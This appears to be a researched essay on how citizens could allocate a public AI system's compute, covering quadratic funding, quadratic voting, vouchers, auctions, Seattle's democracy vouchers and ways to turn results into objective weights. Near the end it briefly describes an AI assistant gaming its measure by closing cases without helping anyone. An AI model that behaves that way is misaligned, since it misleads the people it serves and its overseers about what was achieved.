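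A public AI system with a fixed number of GPU-hours most closely resembles the variant of quadratic funding in *Optimal Allocation of Limited Funds in Quadratic Funding* (Pasquini, 2022). The operator shares out only the pool, in proportion to the formula's totals, and keeps the contributions for a later round. Pasquini concluded that this divides a limited pool efficiently, so that another dollar would do equal good in every project. But the derivation applies the contributor's equation to every person and every project, as if everyone backed them all. With a fixed pool, backing one project takes money from the rest, so a person gains only by backing projects whose next dollar she values above her own average. Nobody can value every project above average, so the conclusion does not follow in general.

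A government could try to enlarge the pool through taxes, but contributors who consider the effect on their own tax bill may then give less. Buterin and colleagues expect this to matter little if most projects benefit a small part of the population and people can only add to a project's funding. If people can also pay to reduce it, funding could stop at a point where another dollar would still yield about $2 of benefit.

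### Rich contributors, kind ones and uninformed ones

The proof measures benefit in dollars, and a dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one. Suppose two people would gain equally from a project, but a dollar means four times as much to the poorer person. The richer person is then willing to pay four times as much for the same gain. Under the formula, the square root of the richer person's contribution is four times that of the poorer person's, so the richer person contributes sixteen times as much. The sums still add up to 1, but they now maximise what people would pay rather than how much better off they would be. Buterin and colleagues assume that society has already distributed resources fairly by some other means.

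They also assume that people act alone and consider only their own benefit. Coordinated giving and fake accounts can seriously violate the first assumption, as a later section discusses. The second does not hold if contributors also value what a project does for one another, and Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) proved in *Fair Decisions through Plurality* that the formula then overfunds the project. The contributors' valuations still add up to 1, but part of that total reflects sympathy for others, so the benefits people receive themselves add up to less than 1. In their example, one project benefits two people, while another benefits a single person with many well-wishers. As the number of well-wishers grows, the second project's share approaches the entire pool.

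Whether this is a fault depends on whether sympathy should count. Miller and colleagues leave it out of their measure of welfare to avoid counting the same benefit twice. Someone without children who contributes to a childhood cancer model gives out of sympathy, and many people would want her contribution to influence what a public AI system works on. The practical complaint is easier to accept. Miller and colleagues interviewed eight volunteers who managed Gitcoin rounds, and six said that quadratic funding gave too much to the most popular projects. One explained that donors lack time to read every description, so they choose names they remember. The sample was small and the interviewers had designed a competing formula, but the volunteers raised the issue in answer to open questions.

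The original proof assumes that contributors know one another's preferences, because each person's best contribution usually depends on what everyone else gives. *Quadratic Funding with Incomplete Information* (Freitas and Maldonado, 2022) drops this assumption and finds that the formula is then efficient only in special cases. In one of these, everyone's benefit grows with the square root of the funding, so each person's best contribution is the same whatever others give.

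How much quadratic funding loses depends on how quickly extra funding stops being useful. Freitas and Maldonado compared it with a planner who knows how preferences vary in the population but not who holds which. In simulations with up to 200 people, quadratic funding lost about a quarter as much as the planner when benefits levelled off slowly, but nearly four times as much when they levelled off quickly. An agency that knows roughly how useful an AI project is could therefore do better by setting the funding itself.

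Even well-informed people may find the calculation too hard. Freitas describes a project with 1,000 contributors who give $1 each, which receives $1 million under the formula. If one of them gives a second dollar, the funding rises by more than $800. He expects most people to ignore such effects and give whatever feels right, in which case the proof does not apply to them. People may also misjudge the project's value. A Gitcoin donor may already use the software she is supporting, but few citizens could put a value on another 100 GPU-hours for a model of nuclear waste.

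The proof also assumes that each extra dollar does less good than the one before, which is untrue of projects that are useless until complete. Buterin and colleagues suggest letting people make and withdraw pledges until a project reaches the sum it needs, so that nobody pays for a partly funded project.

### Equal credits instead of money

If everyone receives the same number of credits, nobody can give more just because he earns more. Twenty-five people who give 1 credit each still produce 625 credits of funding, and one person who gives 25 still produces 25. However, the proof assumes that each contributor gives up something she values. When she contributes money, she stops once her last dollar would do more for her elsewhere. If credits have no other use, she has no reason to stop, and she gives up only the chance to support other projects.

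Suppose the invented town gives each citizen ten credits and divides its 1,000 GPU-hours in proportion to the formula's totals. The 55 majority citizens each give five credits to the antibiotic search and five to the benefits-office assistant, and each of the others gives all ten to one project.

| Project | Calculation | Formula's total | Share of the 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic search | 55² × 5 | 15,125 | 364 |
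| Benefits-office assistant | 55² × 5 | 15,125 | 364 |
| Flood forecasting | 30² × 10 | 9,000 | 217 |
| Minority-language speech model | 15² × 10 | 2,250 | 54 |

The majority makes up 55 per cent of the town and gets 73 per cent of the hours. The speech model's supporters make up 15 per cent of the town and get 5 per cent of the hours, about a third of what they would get if each citizen spent her own ten hours. No project gets enough hours to finish.

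The flood group is twice as large as the speech group, but its project gets four times as many hours. This need not happen when people contribute money and the pool is unlimited. If each doubling of a project's funding is worth the same to every supporter, each member of the flood group does best by contributing half as much as a member of the speech group, because she has twice as many partners. Flood forecasting then gets twice the funding, which is the efficient ratio. With credits, members of both groups give all ten, so the larger group's contributions don't shrink to offset the squaring.

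Credits can still work well if everyone supports many projects and would find one more credit equally useful. Each person who spends a credit on one project then gives up about the same value from their next-best project. A town could also give citizens a reason not to spend everything by letting them keep unspent GPU-hours for private use. But people differ in how much they need private computing, so part of the problem of unequal means would return.

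### Quadratic voting

Quadratic voting uses the same squaring rule to choose between fixed options. A voter spends v² credits to cast v votes on an option, so one vote takes 1 credit, two take 4 and three take 9. Similarly, giving 9 credits to a project in quadratic funding adds 3 to its sum of square roots. Quadratic funding then squares that sum to set the project's funding, while quadratic voting just counts the votes.

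Suppose the town votes on whether to reserve 100 hours for flood forecasting. The 30 citizens who badly want this each spend nine credits to cast three votes, for a total of 90 votes. The other 70 are mildly against it and each spend one credit to cast one vote, for a total of 70. The proposal passes, although it would have lost an ordinary vote 70 to 30. If the opponents had cared as much and also spent nine credits each, they would have won 210 to 90.

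Because the total cost is the square of the number of votes, each vote costs more than the last. The third vote alone costs five credits, so only someone who cares a lot will buy it. If every vote cost the same, someone who cared slightly more about one issue would have reason to spend all their credits on it. With rising prices, someone who cares three times as much should buy about three times as many votes.

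In the original version of quadratic voting, people paid for votes with money. Buterin and colleagues cite a proof by Lalley and Weyl that this produces close to the best results in large populations. Freitas and Maldonado note that this holds even when voters do not know one another's preferences, which makes the failure of quadratic funding under the same conditions surprising. When voters use credits instead of money, quadratic voting has the same weakness as quadratic funding, because a citizen who cares about only one issue gives up nothing by spending all ten credits on it.

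### What real rounds have paid for

Most practical experience with quadratic funding comes from Gitcoin. Its first round, in 2019, combined a $25,000 pool with $13,000 from 200 donors. By 2025 the programme had given more than $60 million to open-source projects, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum focused Open-Source Funding Platform Gitcoin to Close Primary Software Dev Unit* (2025). Much of this paid for Ethereum-related software, and the Ethereum Foundation supplied most of the early matching money. Later rounds also covered causes such as climate and longevity.

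Donors provide a small part of the money. Gitcoin's *GG22 Results & Recap* lists a pool of $1.5 million for the twenty-second round, compared with $294,972 from more than 28,000 donors. The twenty-fourth round, in October and November 2025, distributed over $1.8 million, but only $300,000 of the matching money went through quadratic funding. Gitcoin used other methods, such as direct grants, for the rest. In the two quadratic rounds, 1,286 people gave $36,657, according to the *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective*. Giveth, the donation platform that ran both, added $100,000 to the $6,918 that 328 donors gave in the smaller one, or more than $14 for each dollar donated. Freitas concludes from the general arithmetic that quadratic funding is a way to learn what people want done with money already in hand, but a poor way to raise more. This is not a major drawback for a publicly run AI system,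 since the compute already exists.

Gitcoin ended its long-running grants programme in 2026. *Gitcoin DAO*, a budget report by Gitcoin's head of operations (MathildaDV, 2026), announced monthly campaigns with a one-to-one matching target instead. By mid-year, Gitcoin was moving its funding from open-source software towards local, in-person public goods (Gitcoin second-quarter report, 2026). It still held $10.2 million for matching in July, so it could run more rounds, but at the end of November the newest experiment under discussion on its forum was a different method called commitment pooling.

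Preliminary searches found no quadratic funding round run by a public authority and none devoted to AI projects, though some may exist. However, at least one round has used AI to allocate donations. In this 2025 pilot, which had a $40,000 matching pool, donors gave to bundles of projects and an AI agent divided their money within each bundle, according to Giveth's *Causes QF Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025).

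## What happens when each citizen holds a voucher?

A voucher moves money or compute as soon as its holder hands it to a recipient or provider, whatever anyone else does. Nobody has to combine the holders' choices, and a majority cannot take over a minority's share. In a vote, by contrast, one person's ballot changes the outcome only if the result is close.

Suppose each of the 100 citizens in the invented town holds a voucher for ten GPU-hours, which she can give to one of the four projects or keep for her own use. If everyone gives her voucher away, flood forecasting and the speech model get all the hours they need. The other 55 citizens have to agree on which of their two projects to fund. If 28 choose the antibiotic search and 27 choose the benefits-office assistant, the projects receive 280 and 270 hours, and the town can complete neither.

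The Method of Equal Shares avoids this by working out which project a group has enough hours for and taking those hours from its supporters' accounts. Voucher holders have to organise themselves, and any of them can keep her hours. If the flood group has exactly 30 supporters and one keeps her hours, she loses the forecasts too, because the project needs 300 hours and would get only 290. With 40 supporters, she might keep hers and hope that 30 of the others give. This is the free-rider problem again, and a plain voucher has no matching formula to counter it.

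### What the AI proposals would hand out

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested "universal basic compute" in 2024. According to Business Insider's *OpenAI's Sam Altman has a new idea for a universal basic income*, he said on a podcast that everybody could get a share of the compute of GPT-7, a future OpenAI model. They could use it, resell it or donate it to someone doing cancer research.

A citizen who uses her voucher decides what the model does for her. If she sells it, the buyer decides, and she has in effect received a basic income paid in compute. Only a donation directs the model towards a shared priority, and donating means giving up the resale price. If an hour sells for $3, giving ten hours to a cancer laboratory costs her $30, and those ten hours are very unlikely to decide whether the research succeeds. Resale would also let control concentrate again each month, as people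 with money bought vouchers from people without it.

Altman's version would depend on a single company, which Frazier (2026) considers a danger in itself. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems*, Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, wants Congress to guarantee every American a monthly allowance of tokens, the snippets of text companies use to measure a language model's output. The Treasury would buy tokens in bulk from certified providers, and people could spend them on any certified model. The money would come from a charge on the revenue of the largest AI developers, or from the existing fund that subsidises broadband access.

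Frazier imagines Maria, a restaurant owner in Laredo, Texas. Her landlord, insurer and biggest competitor all use AI against her interests, while her free chatbot stops after five exchanges. With a token allowance, she could get legal help, a business plan or a translation. She would steer AI in the sense that she would set its tasks, and her choice of provider would send some public money to the company that served her best. But the allowance would give her no practical way to get any of those companies to look for an antibiotic, for example.

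Maria might need rent money more than tokens, which is a reason to give her cash instead. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, discuss a similar choice between giving people cash and giving them a stake in the machines that produce most income. They list three reasons for giving something other than cash: people may spend cash badly, their spending may affect others, and the state may provide the good more cheaply. Frazier's bulk purchasing fits the third reason, but its strength depends on the size of the discount, since Maria could buy tokens herself with cash.

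One Project, an organisation that campaigns for democratic control of the economy, instead proposes an AI dividend in *How to Make AI Serve the Public*. The public would receive a share of the productivity gains from AI, collected from AI companies and the industries that AI transforms. Residents would decide together, through participatory budgeting, whether to spend it on retraining, child care, public spaces or something else. This would change what AI systems work on only if residents chose to fund an AI project. One Project relies mainly on citizens' assemblies, government purchasing and licence conditions to set the goals of AI systems. It recommends participatory budgeting for decisions whose priorities the affected communities can meaningfully assess.

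### An auction with people's own money

In August 2026 Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, offered a commercial alternative in *The Future is for Everyone*. He promised free versions of Meta's AI tools for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want to pay for more compute. He wrote that the auction would guarantee everyone the lowest possible price and ensure that capacity went to "whatever people collectively find most valuable".

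The claim about price is plausible. Suppose 150 people each want one hour and only 100 hours are for sale. A common type of auction gives the hours to the 100 highest bidders and charges each of them the highest losing bid. At any lower price, more than 100 people would be willing to buy an hour.

The claim about value has the same weakness as the efficiency proof for quadratic funding, which counts a rich person's dollar the same as a poor person's. The most that person i will bid for an hour is

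bᵢ = vᵢ/λᵢ,

where vᵢ is the benefit she would get from the hour and λᵢ is the benefit she would get from one more dollar. Suppose a bus driver would gain 12 units of benefit from an hour spent preparing for a hearing about her son's schooling, and another dollar is worth one unit to her. She will bid up to $12. A consultant would gain only 5 units from having a presentation polished, but another dollar is worth only a tenth of a unit to him, so he will bid up to $50. The hour goes to the consultant, although it would do the driver more than twice as much good.

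An auction therefore finds the most valuable use only if a dollar matters equally to everyone, or if we ignore differences in what people can afford. A public operator could partly offset these differences by sharing the auction's proceeds equally among citizens. Meta's free versions would also help the driver if they were good enough to prepare her for the hearing.

Zuckerberg wrote that companies should commit "the significant majority" of their compute to people's individual goals and use the rest to train better models. In *Zuckerberg's AI Manifesto Lost it at Compute*, Goodman (2026) objects that the companies would make that division themselves, before any auction. An auction can only share out the compute that its owner puts up for sale.

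| Proposal | Who supplies the budget | What a citizen could steer |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic compute (Altman) | An AI company | Her own tasks, or a cause to which she donates |
| Token floor (Frazier) | The federal government | Her own tasks, and which provider gets her tokens |
| AI dividend (One Project) | The public's share of gains from AI | Public spending, together with other residents |
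| Compute auction (Zuckerberg) | Each bidder | Her own tasks, as far as her money goes |

### Bidding with artificial money

An operator can keep the auction but give each citizen the same number of credits to bid with instead of dollars. The driver and the consultant would then each bid according to what else they could do with their credits. Two organisations have run markets with credits for goods that only one user could have, but neither gave everyone the same budget.

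Feeding America, a charity network that supplies more than 200 food banks in the United States, used to offer each truckload of donated food to the next food bank in a queue. A food bank's place in the queue depended on its need and on how much food it had already received, measured in pounds regardless of type. In 2005, the network gave the food banks an artificial currency, with more going to those serving more poor people, and let them bid for truckloads.

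In *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks* (2022), Prendergast, an economist who helped design the system, analysed the change. The food banks chose very different food from what they had received under the queue. Small food banks obtained 72 per cent more pounds per client than large ones, with little loss of nutritional value. Prendergast estimates that the reallocation raised the value of the food by 21 per cent, or about $115 million a year, because each food bank knew what was already on its shelves and headquarters did not.

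Citizens have the same kind of knowledge about their own tasks, and the food banks are good evidence that budgets can put it to use. But the food banks' bidders were professional food buyers who could learn the going prices from week to week. Most citizens would not follow the price of a GPU-hour that closely, so a market for them would need simple default choices.

Ivan Sutherland's *A Futures Market in Computer Time* (1968) describes how users of a shared computer at Harvard bid for time slots in an artificial currency called yen. Users got their yen back after using the time, so they could not run out at the end of the month or build up a large balance. Higher-ranking users, whose work was considered more important, had larger budgets. Sutherland considered this an advantage because important projects got better access without anyone having to draw up a schedule.

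A market of this kind reflects the priorities used to set its budgets. Feeding America based budgets on need, and Harvard based them on rank. Giving citizens equal budgets would also be a choice of priorities, one that ignores both need and rank.

### Seattle's democracy vouchers

Food banks and programmers bid for things they would use themselves. Seattle has tested whether people will spend vouchers on something shared, in this case election campaigns. In 2015, its voters approved a $3 million-a-year property tax to fund "democracy vouchers", which the city first sent out in 2017.

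In a regular Seattle election cycle, each registered voter receives four $25 vouchers. Other adults can apply if they are citizens, US nationals or permanent residents and have lived in the city for at least 30 days. Voucher holders can give their vouchers to one or more candidates for city office by post, online or through a campaign worker. Candidates qualify by collecting enough signatures and donations of at least $10 from residents, and they must accept limits on donations and spending. According to the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2026 Candidate Toolkit* (2025), residents cannot change an assignment once the commission has received it, and their names and choices become public.

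Few residents give their vouchers away, even though the vouchers have no other use and giving one away takes only a little time and attention.

| Year | Share of residents using vouchers | Paid to candidates | Share of available money paid out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.3% | $1.1 million | 38% |
| 2019 | 6–7% (estimate) | $2.5 million | 58% |
| 2021 | 7.6% | $3.4 million | 50% |
| 2023 | 4.7% | $2.3 million | 44% |
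| 2025 | about 7% (estimate) | $3.7 million | 41% |

The 2017 share comes from *If We Build It, Only Some Will Come*, an experimental study of voucher outreach, and the 2021 and 2023 shares come from Sundberg's *Seattle Renews Its Unique Approach to Public Campaign Financing* (2025). The 2019 estimate assumes that each user returned about as many vouchers as in other years. The 2025 estimate uses the count of 45,773 users in the Seattle Ethics and Elections Commission's *Democracy Voucher Program 2025 Annual Report* and assumes that the adult population has hardly changed since 2021. These shares are low for a free entitlement, but they are higher than the 1.7 per cent of adults who donated to a city campaign in 2015, before the vouchers.

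In 2025, people who used any of their four vouchers used an average of 3.8. Interest in the contest probably matters too, since the highest confirmed share came in 2021, when residents elected a mayor after a heated campaign.

Seattle could not have paid if everyone had used their vouchers. In 2025 it mailed about 517,000 packets of vouchers with a total face value of almost $52 million, but had set aside only $9 million. Cascade PBS, a local news organisation, reported that spending limits on candidates prevent the share of vouchers returned from going much above 10 per cent. A public AI system that promised ten GPU-hours to every citizen would similarly have to either reserve all those hours, and let many go unused, or promise more than it had.

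#### Who used them

Researchers disagree about whether vouchers made donors more representative of the city, partly because they ask different questions. *If We Build It* reports that the number of donors more than tripled in 2017 and that over eight in ten voucher users had never given to a campaign. It also reports that donors became more diverse in age, race, class and gender. Sundberg cites a later study from Stony Brook and Georgetown universities, which found that voucher users were more likely to be young and to have lower incomes.

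In *Campaign Finance Vouchers Do Not Expand the Diversity of Donors*, Yorgason (2024) followed 146,626 people who were registered to vote in Seattle at every city election from 2005 to 2021 to see whose giving rose most when vouchers were introduced. The increase was largest among groups that already gave the most: white, wealthier, older and Democratic residents, and regular voters. She estimates that vouchers produced 117 new donors in the second-highest tenth of incomes for every 100 in the second-lowest. Voucher users were nevertheless less wealthy than people who gave cash. She attributes this to poorer donors replacing their cash with vouchers while richer donors kept giving cash.

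Yorgason's method is better for measuring what vouchers changed because it compares the same people before and after. But anyone registered in 2005 was at least 34 by 2021, so her main results leave out the young adults among whom others found high use. The difference by income is also modest. Still, her results show that removing the cost of giving was not enough to equalise it.

Ignorance explains some of the gap, since only about half the people surveyed in 2019 knew about the programme. But Yorgason found large differences even among frequent voters. Outreach did not close these differences. According to *If We Build It*, the brief contact that campaigns usually make tends to activate people already involved in politics.

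#### What they changed

The effects on elections are easier to see. *The effects of public campaign funding* (Griffith and Noonen, 2022) compared council elections in Seattle with those in other large cities in Washington and California over the voucher programme's first two cycles. Vouchers raised total contributions by 53 per cent, the number of donors by 350 per cent and the number of candidates by 86 per cent. Sitting council members also won less often. Private donations may have fallen in response, but the data were too noisy to be sure.

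More candidates ran in the voucher years, but Yorgason found that they resembled earlier candidates in age, sex, race and income. In 2025, every winner took part in the programme.

*Do Democracy Vouchers help democracy?* (2023) estimates that the vouchers raised voter turnout by 4.9 percentage points. That is surprisingly large, given that only 3 to 8 per cent of residents use them. Either most of the effect came from livelier campaigns reaching people who never returned a voucher, or something other than the vouchers caused part of it.

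Vouchers have not kept large donors out of elections. Candidates who take them accept spending limits, but outside groups can spend without limit on the same race, and Sundberg reports that this spending has risen sharply. An equal allowance of compute would have the same weakness if companies could buy extra hours on the same system.

#### Cost, misuse and legal status

Small payments are expensive to administer. Between 2020 and 2025, the programme paid $10.3 million to candidates and spent $7.4 million on staff, printing, postage, outreach and other running costs, or 72 cents for every dollar paid out. That period includes two years with no payments to candidates. In 2025 alone, overhead was 52 cents per dollar. Digital accounts would save much of the postage, but a compute voucher would still need identity checks and help for people who struggle with the system.

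The best-documented misuse of vouchers involves the people who collect them. In 2021, The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, reported that some collectors for one campaign had used deceptive pitches. Some stood at tables without campaign branding and offered clipboards of replacement vouchers already printed with the candidate's name. The commission's director said such concerns went back to 2019, and he proposed a rule under which a campaign could lose voucher money if its collectors broke it. Paid collectors must now take training. They remain important, since campaigns' own forms brought in 42 per cent of the vouchers in 2025. If citizens could donate compute, the laboratories and companies that wanted it would have similar reasons to send out collectors.

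The commission publishes assignments so that outsiders can check them, but publishing people's private uses of AI would be harmful. Most people would tolerate a public record of their donation to a council candidate, but not one showing that they spent their AI hours asking about bankruptcy or an illness.

The programme has survived a First Amendment challenge. Two residents argued that the tax forced them to pay for other people's political speech, but the Washington Supreme Court unanimously rejected their case in *Elster v. City of Seattle* in July 2019. The US Supreme Court then rejected their appeal (City of Seattle, *US Supreme Court Rejects Democracy Voucher Appeal*, 2020). In August 2025, Seattle's voters renewed the programme for ten years and raised the tax to $4.5 million a year. For a 2026 special election, the city issued two $50 vouchers to residents of one council district.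 No other American city has put a similar programme into practice. Voters in Oakland, California, approved one in 2022, but as of August 2025 the city had not funded it.

### Scientists who fund one another

Seattle's residents could leave their vouchers unused, but *From Funding Agencies to Scientific Agency* (Bollen et al., 2014) proposed a scheme in which giving would be compulsory. Funding agencies would pay every eligible scientist the same sum each year, without any application. Each scientist would then have to give other scientists of her choice a fixed fraction of everything she had received the year before.

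Let B be the basic sum and F the fraction passed on. Once the system has settled, average yearly income T is the basic sum plus what colleagues pass on:

T = B + F × T, so T = B/(1 − F).

If each scientist gets a basic sum of $100,000 and must pass on half of everything they receive, the average scientist receives $200,000, passes on $100,000 and keeps $100,000. A scientist whom nobody chooses still keeps $50,000. One who attracts $500,000 from colleagues has $600,000 and keeps $300,000. She passes on the other $300,000, so the people whom others trust most have the most influence over where money goes next.

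Bollen and colleagues simulated the scheme with citation records from millions of papers, assuming that scientists would fund the people they cite. The simulated money was distributed about as unequally as grants from the two main American funders of research, the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health. This suggests that equal starting sums need not spread money too thinly for large projects. The scheme would also save the time that scientists spend writing and reviewing proposals. But the simulation could not show how people would behave, because citing is free and a scientist who cites a rival's paper may not want to pay for the rival's next one.

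Critics worry that friends would fund each other and that famous scientists would collect more than they could use. Bollen and colleagues would forbid gifts to recent co-authors and close colleagues, and would look for suspicious patterns of exchange. The scheme also relies on scientists being able to judge work in their own field, and most citizens could not judge work on the Genesis challenges.

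Requiring people to give away some of their hours stops them from keeping everything, but it does not make them agree on a project. Suppose the invented town lets each citizen keep five GPU-hours and requires her to give the other five to a project. The antibiotic search and the assistant receive 275 hours between them, flood forecasting receives 150, and the speech model receives 75. Although citizens have given 500 hours in total, no project has enough to finish.

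Vouchers suit the five hours that each citizen keeps. She knows what she needs, quickly finds out whether the service was any good, and can go elsewhere next month. These advantages are weaker for the five hours she gives away, so the town would do better to count those choices together than to let each one move hours by itself. Equal Shares with add-one completion would allocate 400 of the 500 hours to the assistant. That would finish one project, but the 45 citizens who did not support it would get only their private hours from the scheme.

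## How would an AI system act on a budget result?

Once citizens have spent their budgets, the operator has to use the totals to decide what the AI system works on. The operator can interpret the totals in at least three ways, which can lead to very different uses of the same computer.

The most literal way to act on a budget result is to treat it as a list of tasks. In the invented town, the Method of Equal Shares funds the benefits-office assistant, flood forecasting and the speech model, so the operator runs only those. The totals can also set shares of compute. If citizens put 55 per cent of their credits on medicine, medicine gets 55 per cent of the compute hours, and researchers in that field decide what to run. Finally, the percentages can serve as weights in an objective function, a formula that scores every possible plan so that the system can pick the highest-scoring one. Weights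 are attractive for an AI system that chooses its own tasks, because citizens do not have to foresee those tasks.

### Why shares and weights differ

Suppose citizens put 55 per cent of their credits on medicine, 30 per cent on floods and 15 per cent on language, and the system has 1,000 hours. An hour of compute yields one unit of benefit in medicine, two in floods and three in language. The simplest objective function is the weighted sum

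0.55M + 0.30F + 0.15L,

where M, F and L are the benefits in the three areas. An hour spent on medicine adds 0.55 × 1 = 0.55 to the score, an hour on floods adds 0.30 × 2 = 0.60, and an hour on language adds 0.15 × 3 = 0.45. A system that maximises this sum puts all 1,000 hours into floods, although citizens put 70 per cent of their credits elsewhere.

The result changes if the system maximises the weighted sum of logarithms,

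0.55 log M + 0.30 log F + 0.15 log L.

A logarithm rises by the same amount each time the benefit doubles, so the first hours in a neglected area add a lot to the score and each later hour adds less. In an area with weight w that already has h hours, one more hour adds about w/h, however much benefit an hour yields there. The score is highest when w/h is the same in every area, which happens at 550, 300 and 150 hours. This is the Nash product rule in another form, because the logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms.

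| | Medicine | Floods | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of credits | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| Benefit per hour | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Hours under the weighted sum | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hours under the weighted logarithms | 550 | 300 | 150 |

The weighted sum does not particularly favour majorities, since medicine, with 55 per cent, also gets no hours here. The danger for a minority is that a technical estimate can decide where all the hours go. If an hour on floods yielded 1.8 units instead of 2, it would add only 0.54 to the score, and all 1,000 hours would move to medicine. If the operator measured language benefits in a smaller unit, so that an hour yielded five units, all the hours would go to language. There is no natural unit for comparing translated conversations with flood warnings, so whoever chooses the units could have more influence than the voters. With logarithms, a change of unit adds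 a constant to the score and moves no hours.

Real allocations would rarely be so extreme, because researchers run the most useful jobs first and later ones yield less. If benefits grew with the square root of the hours, in the same ratio of 1 to 2 to 3, maximising the weighted sum would give 350 hours to medicine, 416 to floods and 234 to language, which is more than language's 15 per cent. Weights can therefore help a small group whose projects make good use of compute, but they don't guarantee it any hours.

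Logarithms have the opposite fault, because medicine would keep its 550 hours even if an hour there did only a hundredth as much good. In the original example, though, protecting every group lowers the weighted sum only slightly, from 600 when all the hours go to floods to 550 when they are divided into 550, 300 and 150.

Citizens may already have allowed for these differences. If a resident gives credits to flood protection because she thinks compute does the most good there, a system that multiplies her credits by the benefit per hour counts that judgement twice. The ballot should therefore make clear how the operator will use the answers. Asking what share of the hours flood protection should get is different from asking how much a unit of flood protection matters compared with a unit of health, and most people would find the first question much easier.

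### When AI work does not go to plan

A city can get a quote for a playground before residents vote on it, but it is harder to estimate how many hours an AI project will need. If flood forecasting needs 350 hours instead of 300, its 30 supporters have no hours left to contribute, so the operator must abandon the project or take 50 hours from someone else. The 150 hours that Equal Shares leaves unused would be enough, but they are in the accounts of people who did not vote for flood forecasting.

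The operator could hold back 100 hours as a reserve before the count. Each citizen would then have nine hours, and the flood and language groups would no longer have enough hours for their projects without a completion rule. Allocating shares of compute would remove the need for a reserve, because an area whose work proves harder than expected gets less done without taking compute from other areas.

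An antibiotic search that citizens fund may fail, so the operator needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose a full search takes 500 hours, but the operator can tell after 100 hours that half of such searches will fail. Stopping those early cuts the average time from 500 hours to 300. The hours saved should go back to the citizens who funded the search. Otherwise, supporters of risky projects would lose their budgets while everyone else benefited from the early stop.

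The hours that projects need may also fall between rounds as models become more efficient. If all four of the town's projects needed half as many hours, they would take 675 hours in total, and Equal Shares could fund them all. The town could find this out by recounting the old approval ballots with the new figures. It could not safely recount knapsack ballots this way, because voters chose those combinations of projects to fit the old figures. A result in shares can still be applied when projects need fewer hours, but it may no longer reflect what citizens want, since an area that has met its main need would go on receiving the same hours.

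Some tasks harm people who did not support them. Suppose the benefits-office assistant gives each of its 55 supporters one unit of benefit, but wrongly delays payments to 15 other residents and does each of them four units of harm. The total harm of 60 outweighs the total benefit of 55. An approval ballot does not show this, because a blank box can mean indifference or fear. Letting people spend credits against a project would reveal some of the harm, but they would then have to use their credits to avoid being mistreated.

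Finally, a system can do well on a measure without doing what voters meant. If floods occur on two days in every hundred, a model that never predicts one is right 98 per cent of the time. An assistant that maximises the number of closed cases can close them without helping anyone. This problem arises under all three readings but is worst with a weighted sum, because inflated results in one area also draw hours away from the others. Operators can reduce the risk by using several measures, checking cases by hand and asking a project's supporters whether it delivered what they wanted.

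### Limits outside the vote

Legal requirements, safety rules and basic rights should restrict which plans the system may consider, however citizens allocate their budgets. If they were weighted goals instead, enough support for something else could override them. For example, if a breach of medical privacy lowered a plan's score by 100 units but added 101 units in other gains, the plan would score higher with the breach than without it. Under a fixed limit, the operator rules out that plan before comparing scores.

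Other reasons for limiting what a budget result can decide apply whatever formula is used. Children, foreign residents and people in other countries may bear the consequences without having a budget. Some mistakes are also irreversible. People can move hours away from a disappointing project in the next round, but they cannot recall a published design for a dangerous pathogen. And a benefits claimant's right to appeal should not depend on how she and her neighbours allocate their budgets.

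Keeping the system itself under control is part of safety, and it requires testing, monitoring and security. The operator should deduct hours for this work before dividing the rest, because free riding could leave it short if it depended on citizens' budgets. Accountable officials should also keep the power to stop a task or shut down the system.

Legislatures and courts are better placed than a budget vote to set such limits, but broad limits could decide the result before the vote. Zambrano, Contet and colleagues (2026) note in *Privacy-Aware Predictions in Participatory Budgeting* that Cambridge, Massachusetts, received more than 1,300 proposals in one round and cut them to 20 over several months, and describe this stage as poorly documented in most cities. An operator should publish a reason for every exclusion and distinguish "unlawful" or "unsafe" from "not a priority", which is for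 citizens to decide.

### People who disagree about the facts

So far, the weights in the objective function have been fixed. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi supports this when people share the same beliefs about what each plan will lead to. In that case, a plan maximises a fixed weighted sum of people's benefits if it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other plan would make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Critch and Russell (2017) proved in *Servant of Many Masters* that this no longer holds when beliefs differ.

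In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of benefit from a whole cake, 20 from half and none from nothing. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Both prefer this bet, but a robot with fixed weights cannot offer 27 to both.

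The robot instead has to update the weights as it learns what has happened. Person i's weight becomes proportional to

wᵢ × Pᵢ(observations),

where wᵢ is her starting weight and Pᵢ is the probability she gave in advance to what the robot has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake changes them to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or nine to one. The robot also uses each person's own beliefs to judge which choices are good for that person.

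In the town, the rule would shift influence towards people whose predictions came true. Suppose the flood group has a weight of 0.30 and thinks a severe flood is 60 per cent likely, while the majority has a weight of 0.55 and puts the chance at 20 per cent. If the flood comes, the flood group's weight becomes 0.18 and the majority's 0.11, so the flood group now counts for more. If it does not, the weights become 0.12 and 0.44.

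This would be hard to reconcile with equal budgets, since citizens who predicted badly would lose influence over matters they have every right to a say in. The bet also delivers only 30 units in total, whatever the colour of the cake, while halving the cake delivers 40. Alice and Bob both expect to gain only because at least one of them is badly wrong. Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob know each other's beliefs and have stopped changing their own, whereas citizens can still learn from experts and from one another. A public operator would do better to give citizens good forecasts before they vote and equal budgets again in the next round. The result is more relevant to the case Critch and Russell had in mind, where companies or states are deciding whether to share one powerful system, because they may refuse to join unless the terms look good by their own predictions.

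### AI models that divide the money

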